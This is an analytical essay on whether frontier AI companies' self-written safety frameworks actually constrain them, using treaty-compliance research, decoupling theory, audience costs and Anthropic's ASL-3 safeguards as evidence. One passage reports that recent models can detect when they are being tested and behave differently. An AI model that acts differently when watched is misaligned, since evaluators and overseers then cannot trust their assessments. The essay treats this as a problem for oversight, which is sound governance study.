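# Can safety frameworks bind those who already control a powerful AI capability?

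## What it means to bind someone who already has the capability

A safety framework is a published set of rules for what the party it covers will or will not do when a technology reaches a given level of danger. In artificial intelligence, that party is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company writes its own rules. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these documents address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking, and AI systems that act on their own.

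The companies under these rules are capability holders, meaning they already have the technology that the rules cover. The same was true of the nuclear powers when they signed arms treaties and of chemical manufacturers when they wrote codes of conduct for their own plants. People have long disputed whether such rules restrain anyone, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish obeying a rule from changing behavior because of it.

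### Binding and compliance

A rule binds an actor when it changes what the actor does in a case where the actor would prefer to do otherwise. Compliance is weaker, since it requires only that the actor's conduct match the rule, whether or not the rule caused it.

On a farm track so full of potholes that nobody drives faster than 40 km/h, a speed limit of 100 has no effect. An inspector would record perfect compliance, but nobody would speed up if the council removed the sign. The limit could begin to bind only if the council repaved the track. Then somebody would want to drive at 130, and it would matter whether the sign made them slow down.

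The test compares what the actor did with what it would have done without the rule, and nobody can observe the latter. Most records of compliance are therefore weak evidence. The informative cases are those in which the actor gave something up to comply, such as by releasing a product late or losing a contract. Even then, the rule may be only part of the reason, since the actor may also have feared a lawsuit, or a technical fault may have delayed the product anyway. Counting signatures has a similar problem, because those who sign a promise may already have meant to behave that way, a selection effect that makes the promise look effective.

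Rules can bind to different degrees. A rule that delays a release by two weeks binds slightly. A rule can also work by changing what people want. For example, a company that has employed a testing team for three years may no longer wish to skip the tests. The rule then no longer visibly conflicts with the company's preferences, but one can still judge whether it binds by comparing what the company does with what it would do if the rule had never existed.

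### What prior possession changes

Prior possession means that the holder already has the working technology when someone starts writing the rule. Drug licensing works the opposite way. A company may own the molecule, but it may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA refuses if the evidence is weak. The company produces the evidence because delay hurts it.

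*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines a similar system, the FDA's review of medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation afterwards. Rost rates the accountability of this process as strong. Most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess, and none uses generative AI.

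Once a company has a capability, it is too late to withhold permission to acquire it. Staff can use a trained model on the company's own servers for research or programming before any customer has access. A government can still forbid the model's sale or order the company to switch it off, but the government then has to act first and take the blame for removing something people already use. The closest a company can come to giving up the capability is to delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Some frameworks go that far, while others go no further than pausing development.

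The holder also knows more than any overseer. Rost argues that all oversight depends on an overseer who can evaluate what they oversee. Rost drew this pattern from six cases, was the only person to rate them, and presents it as a hypothesis because the cases with the most capable AI also have the weakest institutions. If a trade secret prevents evaluation, disclosure solves the problem. But recent models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which would be a problem even for an inspector with full access to the weights and training logs. The company has this problem too, so it can know far more about its model than a regulator does and still not know enough to evaluate it.

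Those who hold a capability also differ in whether they must consent to being bound. A state with nuclear weapons can choose whether to join a treaty, whereas a legislature can impose rules on a company without its agreement. But legislators who cannot tell what level of capability is dangerous tend to borrow from people who can. The European Union and California have both built legal duties around the companies' own safety frameworks.

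An AI company does not yet have next year's model, and its safety framework deals largely with capabilities that no model had when the company wrote it. In that respect the framework resembles licence conditions, but the company both drafts the conditions and grants itself the licence. It also already has the chips, staff and method to make the next model.

### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks then in existence and lists nine recurring elements. About five of these matter for binding. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers stated safeguards, and an evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. The framework then names the required safeguard, who decides whether it is good enough, and who may amend the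 document. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for updating the text.

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company called Larch has finished a model called Heron and works under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is among the more detailed frameworks. It sets two thresholds for hacking. "High" covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" covers, among other things, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

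1. Larch asks whether the framework applies to Heron at all. It applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no earlier safeguards report addresses. Heron is a large new model, so the answer is easy. For a modest update six months later it might not be, and in doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a body of the company's own leaders, has the final word. *Larch's judgement decides.*
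2. Larch runs automated tests. It has fixed in advance a score that would indicate High capability, say 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks, and Heron gets 64. The score is a fact. *Larch's judgement chose the tasks and the 60.*
3. The advisory group considers whether Heron has crossed the threshold. A score of 64 does not settle this, because the determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group may ask for a deeper study, with outside experts if it wants them. Suppose it does, and then declares Heron High. *Larch's judgement decides.*
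4. High capability in hacking requires security against theft of the model, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Staff describe these safeguards in a report, and the advisory group assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm with figures: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put no figure on "sufficiently". *Larch's judgement decides.*
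5. The advisory group recommends, and Larch's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. *Larch's judgement decides, at a higher level.*
6. Suppose a rival has just released an equally capable model with thin safeguards. Larch may then relax its own, under an escape clause, a provision that lets an actor loosen its commitments in stated circumstances. It must confirm the facts rigorously, find that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and acknowledge the change in public. *Larch's judgement decides all of this but the last condition*, which any outsider can check.
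7. Larch can rewrite steps one to six. No outside body has to agree. A change that the governed actor makes alone is a unilateral revision.

If the group had found Heron to be Critical, a stricter rule would have required Larch to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which Larch would also write.

Companies do not always judge in their own favour. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first time it had put a model at that level. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework as Astra approached that threshold. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.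 Even so, the company was both classifying the model and rewriting the rules that apply to Critical models.

Outside organisations are taking on some of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as independent assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. An assessor on site can contradict a company's reading of its own tests, which bears on steps two to four. But version 2 of the framework gave no outsider a vote at step five.

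The discretion in Heron's case is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. The scores rate only the documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But vague wording also makes the counterfactual test hard to run, because an outsider cannot tell what the rule required.

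Thresholds also vary between companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected from it. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 had no threshold for hacking. Companies also often rely on their own private tests, so outsiders can hardly verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

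Companies often amend their frameworks, mostly in ways that reduce what the frameworks commit them to. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A reader relying on the companies' own accounts of their revisions would have missed 30 per cent of all material changes, including additions, or 64 per cent on a stricter count. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Weakening a commitment may also be a sensible correction of a rule that proved useless, but outsiders usually lack the information to tell.

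### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first framework, the earliest entry in METR's *Published company policies*, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a first version of its own, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later.

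The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists voluntary commitments by AI companies. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. The strongest pledge is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. Two other passages soften this pledge because companies are to proceed "only if they assess" for themselves that the remaining risk is low enough, and their approaches "may evolve" if they explain the change in public.

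METR counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, and Zhu counted the same number in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the easiest promise in the Seoul commitments. Among the twelve companies with frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs before Seoul, so the commitments cannot explain them. The deadline probably did matter for some of the others. xAI's first draft dates from 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. This is a small instance of binding, because it only got xAI to publish a draft.

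People hold four views on whether the frameworks can bind a company to anything more demanding. Some think a framework written by a capability holder mainly records what the holder already meant to do and makes those plans, and the power it already has, look legitimate. Others think a published promise does bind, because it becomes harder to break as the company's reputation, staff, customers and working habits come to depend on it. A more sceptical group trusts only an outside power, such as a court, regulator or rival state, that can inspect the holder and penalise it. And some think a holder will keep a burdensome commitment only as long as its competitors keep it too.

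## The view that frameworks ratify existing power

Sceptics of safety frameworks tend to make three claims together. They say a framework doesn't change what the company does, because the company wrote into it only what it already planned to do. They also say that the framework nonetheless makes the company's power look rightful (legitimation), and that it takes the place of stronger rules a legislature might otherwise have passed.

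On this view, frameworks ratify existing power even when companies act in good faith. The people who build a powerful model are often the only ones who know enough to write rules for it. They write rules they can accept and then follow them, so the company's reputation improves while its model and plans stay the same. When a legislator asks why the state should not intervene, the company can truthfully point to a published framework and a record of following it.

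### Rules that follow power

Most of the evidence on whether such rules change anything comes from the study of treaties. The political scientist Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that international rules reflect the distribution of power among states and have minimal influence of their own. He assumed that no government stands above states, that every state has some means of attacking the others, that no state can be certain what another intends, that all states want to survive, and that all think strategically about how to do so. He concluded that states fear each other and try to become stronger than their rivals. They do sign agreements, but each worries that the other will gain more or cheat. The agreements that overcome both worries roughly match the power each side already has, as the superpowers' arms agreements did during the Cold War.

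In this view, the strongest states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to fit, since it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer's own example was NATO, which he considered an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He reported that, with the Soviet Union gone, realists expected NATO either to disappear or to rebuild itself around the new balance of power. NATO survived and grew, but this is little evidence for or against the realist view, because realists had allowed for both its disappearance and its survival in a new form.

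Governments spend a lot of effort on institutions, which is hard to explain if institutions matter so little. Mearsheimer thought American policymakers disliked realism for ideological reasons and preferred a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this hard to reconcile with realism's dominant role in policy discussions. Ruggie (1995) added that American officials after 1945 pursued institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed them. Mearsheimer could have given a better answer, because he also held that strong states use institutions to keep their power. But an institution that helps a state keep its power has an effect, even if that effect falls on others.

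The argument applies only partly to AI companies because OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike the states Mearsheimer describes, have a government above them. The comparison is closest where that government does not intervene, and Rost describes the companies' voluntary commitments as the governance actually operating for the most capable AI systems.

### Agreements that require little

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had reported that states mostly kept their treaties under little threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubted that this record meant much. They imagined a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The two districts' orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes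 that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether her own orchestras now play easier music.

States can choose treaties that require little change from them. Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To estimate what states would have done, they suggested using the situation at signing or the trend beforehand. A treaty that caps tariffs at 50 per cent has no depth for a country whose tariffs were already at 30 per cent and falling.

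They used a model of two trading countries to show why deep treaties should be rare without strong enforcement. Each country gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more in the short run if only the other one does. Let C be a country's payoff per round when both keep the treaty, D its payoff in a round when it alone cheats, and N its payoff when there is no treaty. If the penalty for cheating is T rounds without a treaty, then cheating does not pay as long as

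D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N)

Here δ is the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the temptation to cheat and the right side is the punishment. As the required cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and started both countries at tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5 per cent then needed two rounds of punishment. Even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

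The treaties Downs and colleagues examined mostly fitted this prediction. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The exceptions were the arms agreements from the end of the Cold War, which made large cuts and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues partly discounted these because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it makes it difficult for any agreement that requires large changes without enforcement to count as evidence against their argument.

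Sceptics of AI frameworks can use only part of this argument. Downs and colleagues thought deep agreements were possible if they carried a credible penalty, and cited the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers along with near-automatic approval of retaliation. Sceptics can still use their measure of depth, which is how far an agreement changes what its members would have done without it. By that measure, the promise made at Seoul to publish a framework had no depth for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already published theirs. The White House Accord of September 2026 looks similarly shallow if, as its critics say, the six signatories already operated every control in it. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready has depth only for a company that would otherwise carry on without them.

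### Who signs

The selection effect raises a related difficulty, which has been studied unusually closely in international monetary law. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty forbids signatories to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Governments accept it voluntarily, and the IMF does not directly reward them for signing. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories. She attributed this to reputation, since a government that restricts payments looks worse if it has promised not to.

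Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that this resembled testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. She used Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before countries signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

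Researchers cannot directly measure some of the reasons governments sign, such as a commitment to open markets. Von Stein estimated one equation for the decision to sign and two for restrictions, one for signatories and one for non-signatories, and allowed the unmeasured influences on signing and restricting to be correlated. With that correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. The effort of qualifying deters governments that do not mean to comply, so signing is evidence that a government intends to comply but does little to make it do so.

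Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also pointed out that a government may lift its restrictions early because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty has already changed its behaviour. When they reran von Stein's model without the correction for unmeasured influences, her estimate rose only from 13 points to 16. Other modelling choices, above all the treatment of time, accounted for most of the gap between her estimate and Simmons's 27.

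Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the case with a model that made weaker assumptions about the unmeasured influences. They estimated that signing had an average effect of 5.9 points on the countries that signed and would have had an effect of 10.5 points on those that did not, which suggests that the non-signatories stayed out partly because they had more to change. The effect on signatories lasted about ten years. For signatories, their model and von Stein's give opposite directions for the effect of the unmeasured influences, so it is more credible that signing had a modest effect, even without a formal penalty, than that any of these figures is correct.

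Screening has some value too, because a promise that demands a lot of an AI company could show outsiders whether it intends to be careful. But signing the Seoul commitments required almost nothing of a company, and no body checked whether the signatories were ready to keep them. Several then failed to even publish a framework.

### Rules kept apart from the work

A company can adopt a rule, hire people to administer it and file reports under it without changing how it runs its main business. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the surrounding society regards them as proper. Meyer and Rowan called the rules behind these structures myths. An organisation that adopts these rules gains legitimacy, resources and stability, whether or not its work improves. To keep the rules from interfering with its daily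 work, it separates the two, which they called decoupling, and relies on good faith rather than inspection.

Suppose an AI company has a risk committee with a budget, monthly meetings and detailed minutes, but other people set the release dates and never read those minutes. The company could honestly show a visitor plenty of evidence that the committee exists. The visitor would learn more by asking which release dates had changed because of the committee's advice. OpenAI's decision to let outside assessors work inside the company is some evidence against this kind of decoupling there, since a company whose safety processes are separate from its real work has reason to keep inspectors away from that work. The evidence is limited because a company can admit assessors and then ignore them.

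The harsher charge of "ethics washing" is that companies publish ethical principles to hold off binding law. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made this charge in 2019 against the group's own guidelines. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He said that members friendly to industry insisted on dropping the phrase, and that companies were cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation. Five years later, the European Union's AI Act banned social scoring but did not address lethal autonomous weapons, because it exempted military uses. The guidelines may have delayed or softened the law, but they did not prevent it.

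### Rules that only incumbents can afford

People who complain of ethics washing generally want more regulation, while those who allege regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, often want less. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

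Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If a testing and audit programme costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. A large company that already runs the programme voluntarily loses nothing when a legislature makes it compulsory, but its smaller rival has to find the $20 million.

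Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed to the Californian law that Anthropic had supported, which requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. This is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a mid-sized competitor just above the line, or for a developer that gives its model away and, once above the line, has no large revenue to cover the cost of complying. The companies can also point out that several of them called for binding federal oversight of themselves in September 2026, but a company that expected to gain from a rule would ask for it too. A company's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be stronger evidence.

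### What would refute the sceptics

The claim that frameworks change nothing is hard to reconcile with the claim that they displace stronger rules, because a document with no effect on anyone could not lead a legislature to hold back or burden a smaller rival. A sceptic can consistently reply that a framework changes what legislators and competitors do but changes nothing for the company that wrote it. But if the framework protects the company, the company risks losing that protection by breaking it openly, which gives it at least some reason to comply when it would rather not.

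One well-documented case would refute the claim that frameworks never change what the companies that write them do. A company would have to give up something it wanted, such as an early release, to follow a rule in its framework, and its plans from before the rule would have to show that it would otherwise have gone ahead. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor with a similar model and no such rule had released on time. A single case would not show how often this happens.

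The claim that safety frameworks legitimize a company's power is about what other people believe, so an experiment could test it. Researchers could give legislators or voters the same description of an AI company, mention its safety framework to a random half of them, and ask everyone how much freedom the company should have. If the framework made no difference, or made people more suspicious, that would be evidence against the claim. If it made people more trusting, researchers would still need to find out whether the company had earned that trust, because a framework that really restrained the company should also improve its reputation.

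Company frameworks do not always displace legislation, since both the European Union and California have passed laws that build on them. The sceptic can still make the narrower claim that the frameworks set the upper limit of what the law then requires. A legal duty would refute that claim if the companies resisted it, none of their frameworks contained it when the legislature took it up, and it survived into the final law.

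## The view that frameworks bind through reputation and routine

People who think published frameworks can bind point out that breaking a rule often takes an organisation more effort than following it. Someone has to propose the breach, persuade colleagues and explain it to outsiders who have read the rule. On this view, a rule can restrain even a very powerful actor without a court or inspector to enforce it, because the actor depends on its own routines and on other people's trust.

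### Why states might keep their treaties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made this argument about treaties. They granted that nobody could prove either that states generally keep their agreements or that states keep them only when it suits them. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a compliance rate. So they adopted the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and argued that it was plausible.

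They argued in part that a foreign ministry doesn't have the staff to keep working out whether each treaty still serves the country's interests, so it follows the rule until something important changes, and any official who wants to break it has to persuade everyone else. States also spend years negotiating treaties, with many ministries involved, so the final text usually suits them fairly well. Other governments also react more strongly to a broken promise than to the same act without one. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have made some limited military or political response, but building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put cooperation of every kind at risk.

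The point about negotiation supports the argument less than it seems to, because a treaty that suits everyone who signs it may require little of them. Downs and colleagues later raised this objection. The point about broken promises is stronger because it explains how signing could change what a state does after its interests shift.

Chayes and Chayes thought states rarely breached treaties deliberately, and more often did so because the text was ambiguous, they lacked the means to comply, or the change needed more time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report how much they used. Most of those that failed were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, so threatening them would not have produced it.

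Their answer to suspected cheating was what they called jawboning, in which other states ask for a justification, examine it, and eliminate the excuses one by one until the offender must either conform or openly defy the rule. Their main example was a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

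Jawboning was backed by other pressure, though. The United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and it accepted a ban on ivory imports after hints of sanctions and a threat to move the next treaty meeting from Kyoto. These cases show that states can be moved without military force, but they don't show that explanation alone is enough.

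Ambiguity is the most relevant of the three problems for AI companies, and one of Chayes and Chayes's examples closely resembles a company's safety review. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences, and Congress insisted that it follow the strict reading of the ABM Treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check each proposed test against internal rules. Chayes and Chayes thought the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union.

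A rule is easier to defend when outsiders can see whether someone has broken it. From 1954, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with modest results, because nobody could monitor captains on the open ocean. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. This was expensive for operators but easy for shipping authorities to check, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Tanker operators answer to governments, so the case doesn't prove that reputation was enough. But it suggests that a promise to run a named safeguard on every public model would be harder to evade than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

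### Why a dominant state would accept limits

A state strong enough to ignore the others still needs a reason to accept a rule. Ikenberry, in *After Victory*, looked for one in the settlements after major wars, from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War. A state that has just won such a war is unusually powerful, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The victor can calm both fears by tying itself to institutions that limit what it may do. It gives up some gains now, and in return the others accept an order that favours it and may outlast its lead, which brings it larger gains later.

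Ikenberry argued that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in a review by Roland, 2003). In such an order, a state gains less from being the strongest, so weaker states have less to fear from it.

Mearsheimer also thought that strong states use institutions to keep their power, but he and Ikenberry disagree about whether the strong state accepts real restraint in return. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted that institutions such as NATO bind their leading members. The law of the sea negotiations give some support to that doubt. The United States sponsored them, but after more than ten years a new American administration rejected the result.

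An AI company needs the consent of researchers who could work elsewhere, customers who could buy from a rival, and governments that could regulate it more heavily. A safety framework may reassure all of them, which would give the company a reason to keep it. That reason weakens if the company needs them less, for example because its product is so far ahead that customers would stay whatever it did.

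### The price of backing down

A public promise can also give an actor a new reason to keep its word. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down faces audience costs, the penalties that people at home and abroad impose for retreating after a public stand. These penalties grow as the confrontation continues. A leader who risks them shows the other side that he is serious, and he may also lock himself into a position he would otherwise have given up.

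In this model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. The balance of military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders have already taken it into account. This matters for binding powerful actors, because even a powerful state can have voters who punish its leader.

Fearon was writing about threats, but the reasoning carries over to safety promises in a simple form. Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, A the cost its audience would impose for a breach, and p the probability that the audience notices and agrees that it was a breach. If nothing else restrains the company, it keeps the promise when

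p × A > G

Suppose skipping a safeguard would earn a company $40 million, and being caught would cost it $100 million in lost contracts and departing staff. The company keeps its promise only if the chance of being caught is above 40 per cent. Publishing the promise raises the cost of being caught, while vague wording lowers the chance of it.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit them to acting. They left the time, place and trigger vague, which let them later say that the other side's action was not the kind they had meant. The public also cared more about whether the policy was good than whether the leader was consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that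 opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect to be punished heavily for bluffing don't bluff, so the prospect of punishment deters them without any punishment appearing in the record. Snyder and Borghard tried to get around this problem by studying how leaders made decisions during each crisis. They concluded that leaders avoided bluffing mostly because empty threats are bad policy.

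These findings are discouraging for AI frameworks because companies also write their promises loosely, and customers who want a better model are unlikely to punish a company for releasing one. Audience costs are more plausible when the promise is precise and the audience cares about its substance, as some of a company's own safety researchers do.

### The nuclear taboo

States have built roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two of them in war, both in 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but not why nuclear powers have also held back against countries that could not retaliate in kind. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that first use has become so stigmatised that the prohibition works like a taboo. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a taboo differs from an ordinary preference in that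 people's sense that the act is wrong should not change easily when its costs and benefits do.

Researchers can test that by changing the benefits. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to consider a nuclear and a conventional strike, and varied each strike's chance of success. Support for the nuclear strike rose when it was more likely to succeed than the conventional one, and rose further as the gap widened. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons were worried about setting a precedent and did not give a moral reason, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011). *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear use was weak and depended largely on military usefulness.

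Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a harsher choice in a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority put the lives of American troops and the aims of the war ahead of the lives of foreign civilians, even when that meant using nuclear weapons to kill millions of them.

People approve of a nuclear strike more easily in a survey than in a real war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that these experiments used invented scenarios without real political stakes, and built their own around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed no view in Sagan and Valentino's scenario, whereas foreign policy elites would probably speak out against an actual proposal. Allies might object too. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would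 probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while more Western Europeans would doubt that it was just.

The experiments make it unlikely that moral revulsion among American voters is what restrains presidents. They don't rule out a taboo among officials, though some officials seriously considered preventive nuclear war early in the Cold War. A rule can also bind through worry about precedent. A president who used nuclear weapons today would end a long record of non-use, so past restraint has created a reason for restraint that didn't exist in 1946.

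AI companies face temptation more often than nuclear-armed governments do. A company loses revenue every week it holds back a finished model, while most of those governments go decades without a war in which a nuclear strike would look useful.

### How a policy moved a company's engineers

The most detailed claim that a framework changed an AI company's conduct comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he originally wanted the frameworks to try out practices that regulation could later require, build agreement about the risks of AI and how to reduce them, and create a "forcing function" that pushes a company to act with urgency. The idea is that a company that has said publicly which safeguards it needs will work hard to avoid the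 embarrassment of not having them, even if the promise isn't unbreakable.

His best example is a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, when it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. These safeguards, which the company's policy called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard, were meant to stop people with little expertise from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons. In particular, the models had to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their refusals.

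The main tool was a set of classifiers, systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Karnofsky says researchers gave them priority largely because of the policy, but building them was only part of the job:

- Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and adapt those systems as the classifiers changed.
- Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide who should get an exemption.
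- Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

These teams had different managers and priorities, and some of the people involved disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership supported, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, some teams would have prioritised the defences, others would not, and the result would have been weak.

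The policy seems to have bound parts of Anthropic more than the company as a whole. Its leaders had chosen the goal, but many of the people who had to achieve it were busy with other work. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes expected of a bureaucracy, where a rule stays in place and its opponents have to argue against it. Their point about justification also applies, because Anthropic published a report on how it met the standard, and when staff proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

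A company that can change its rules on its own may still find it hard to do so quickly. Karnofsky began pushing for the third version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company adopted it a year later.

Karnofsky is judging a project he helped invent and was paid to advise on, and he couldn't observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Fear of lawsuits or scandal might have produced similar defences. But he makes concessions that a pure advocate might have left out. He isn't sure the defences were worth the effort, and he calls the policy's effect on the security of Anthropic's models mixed.

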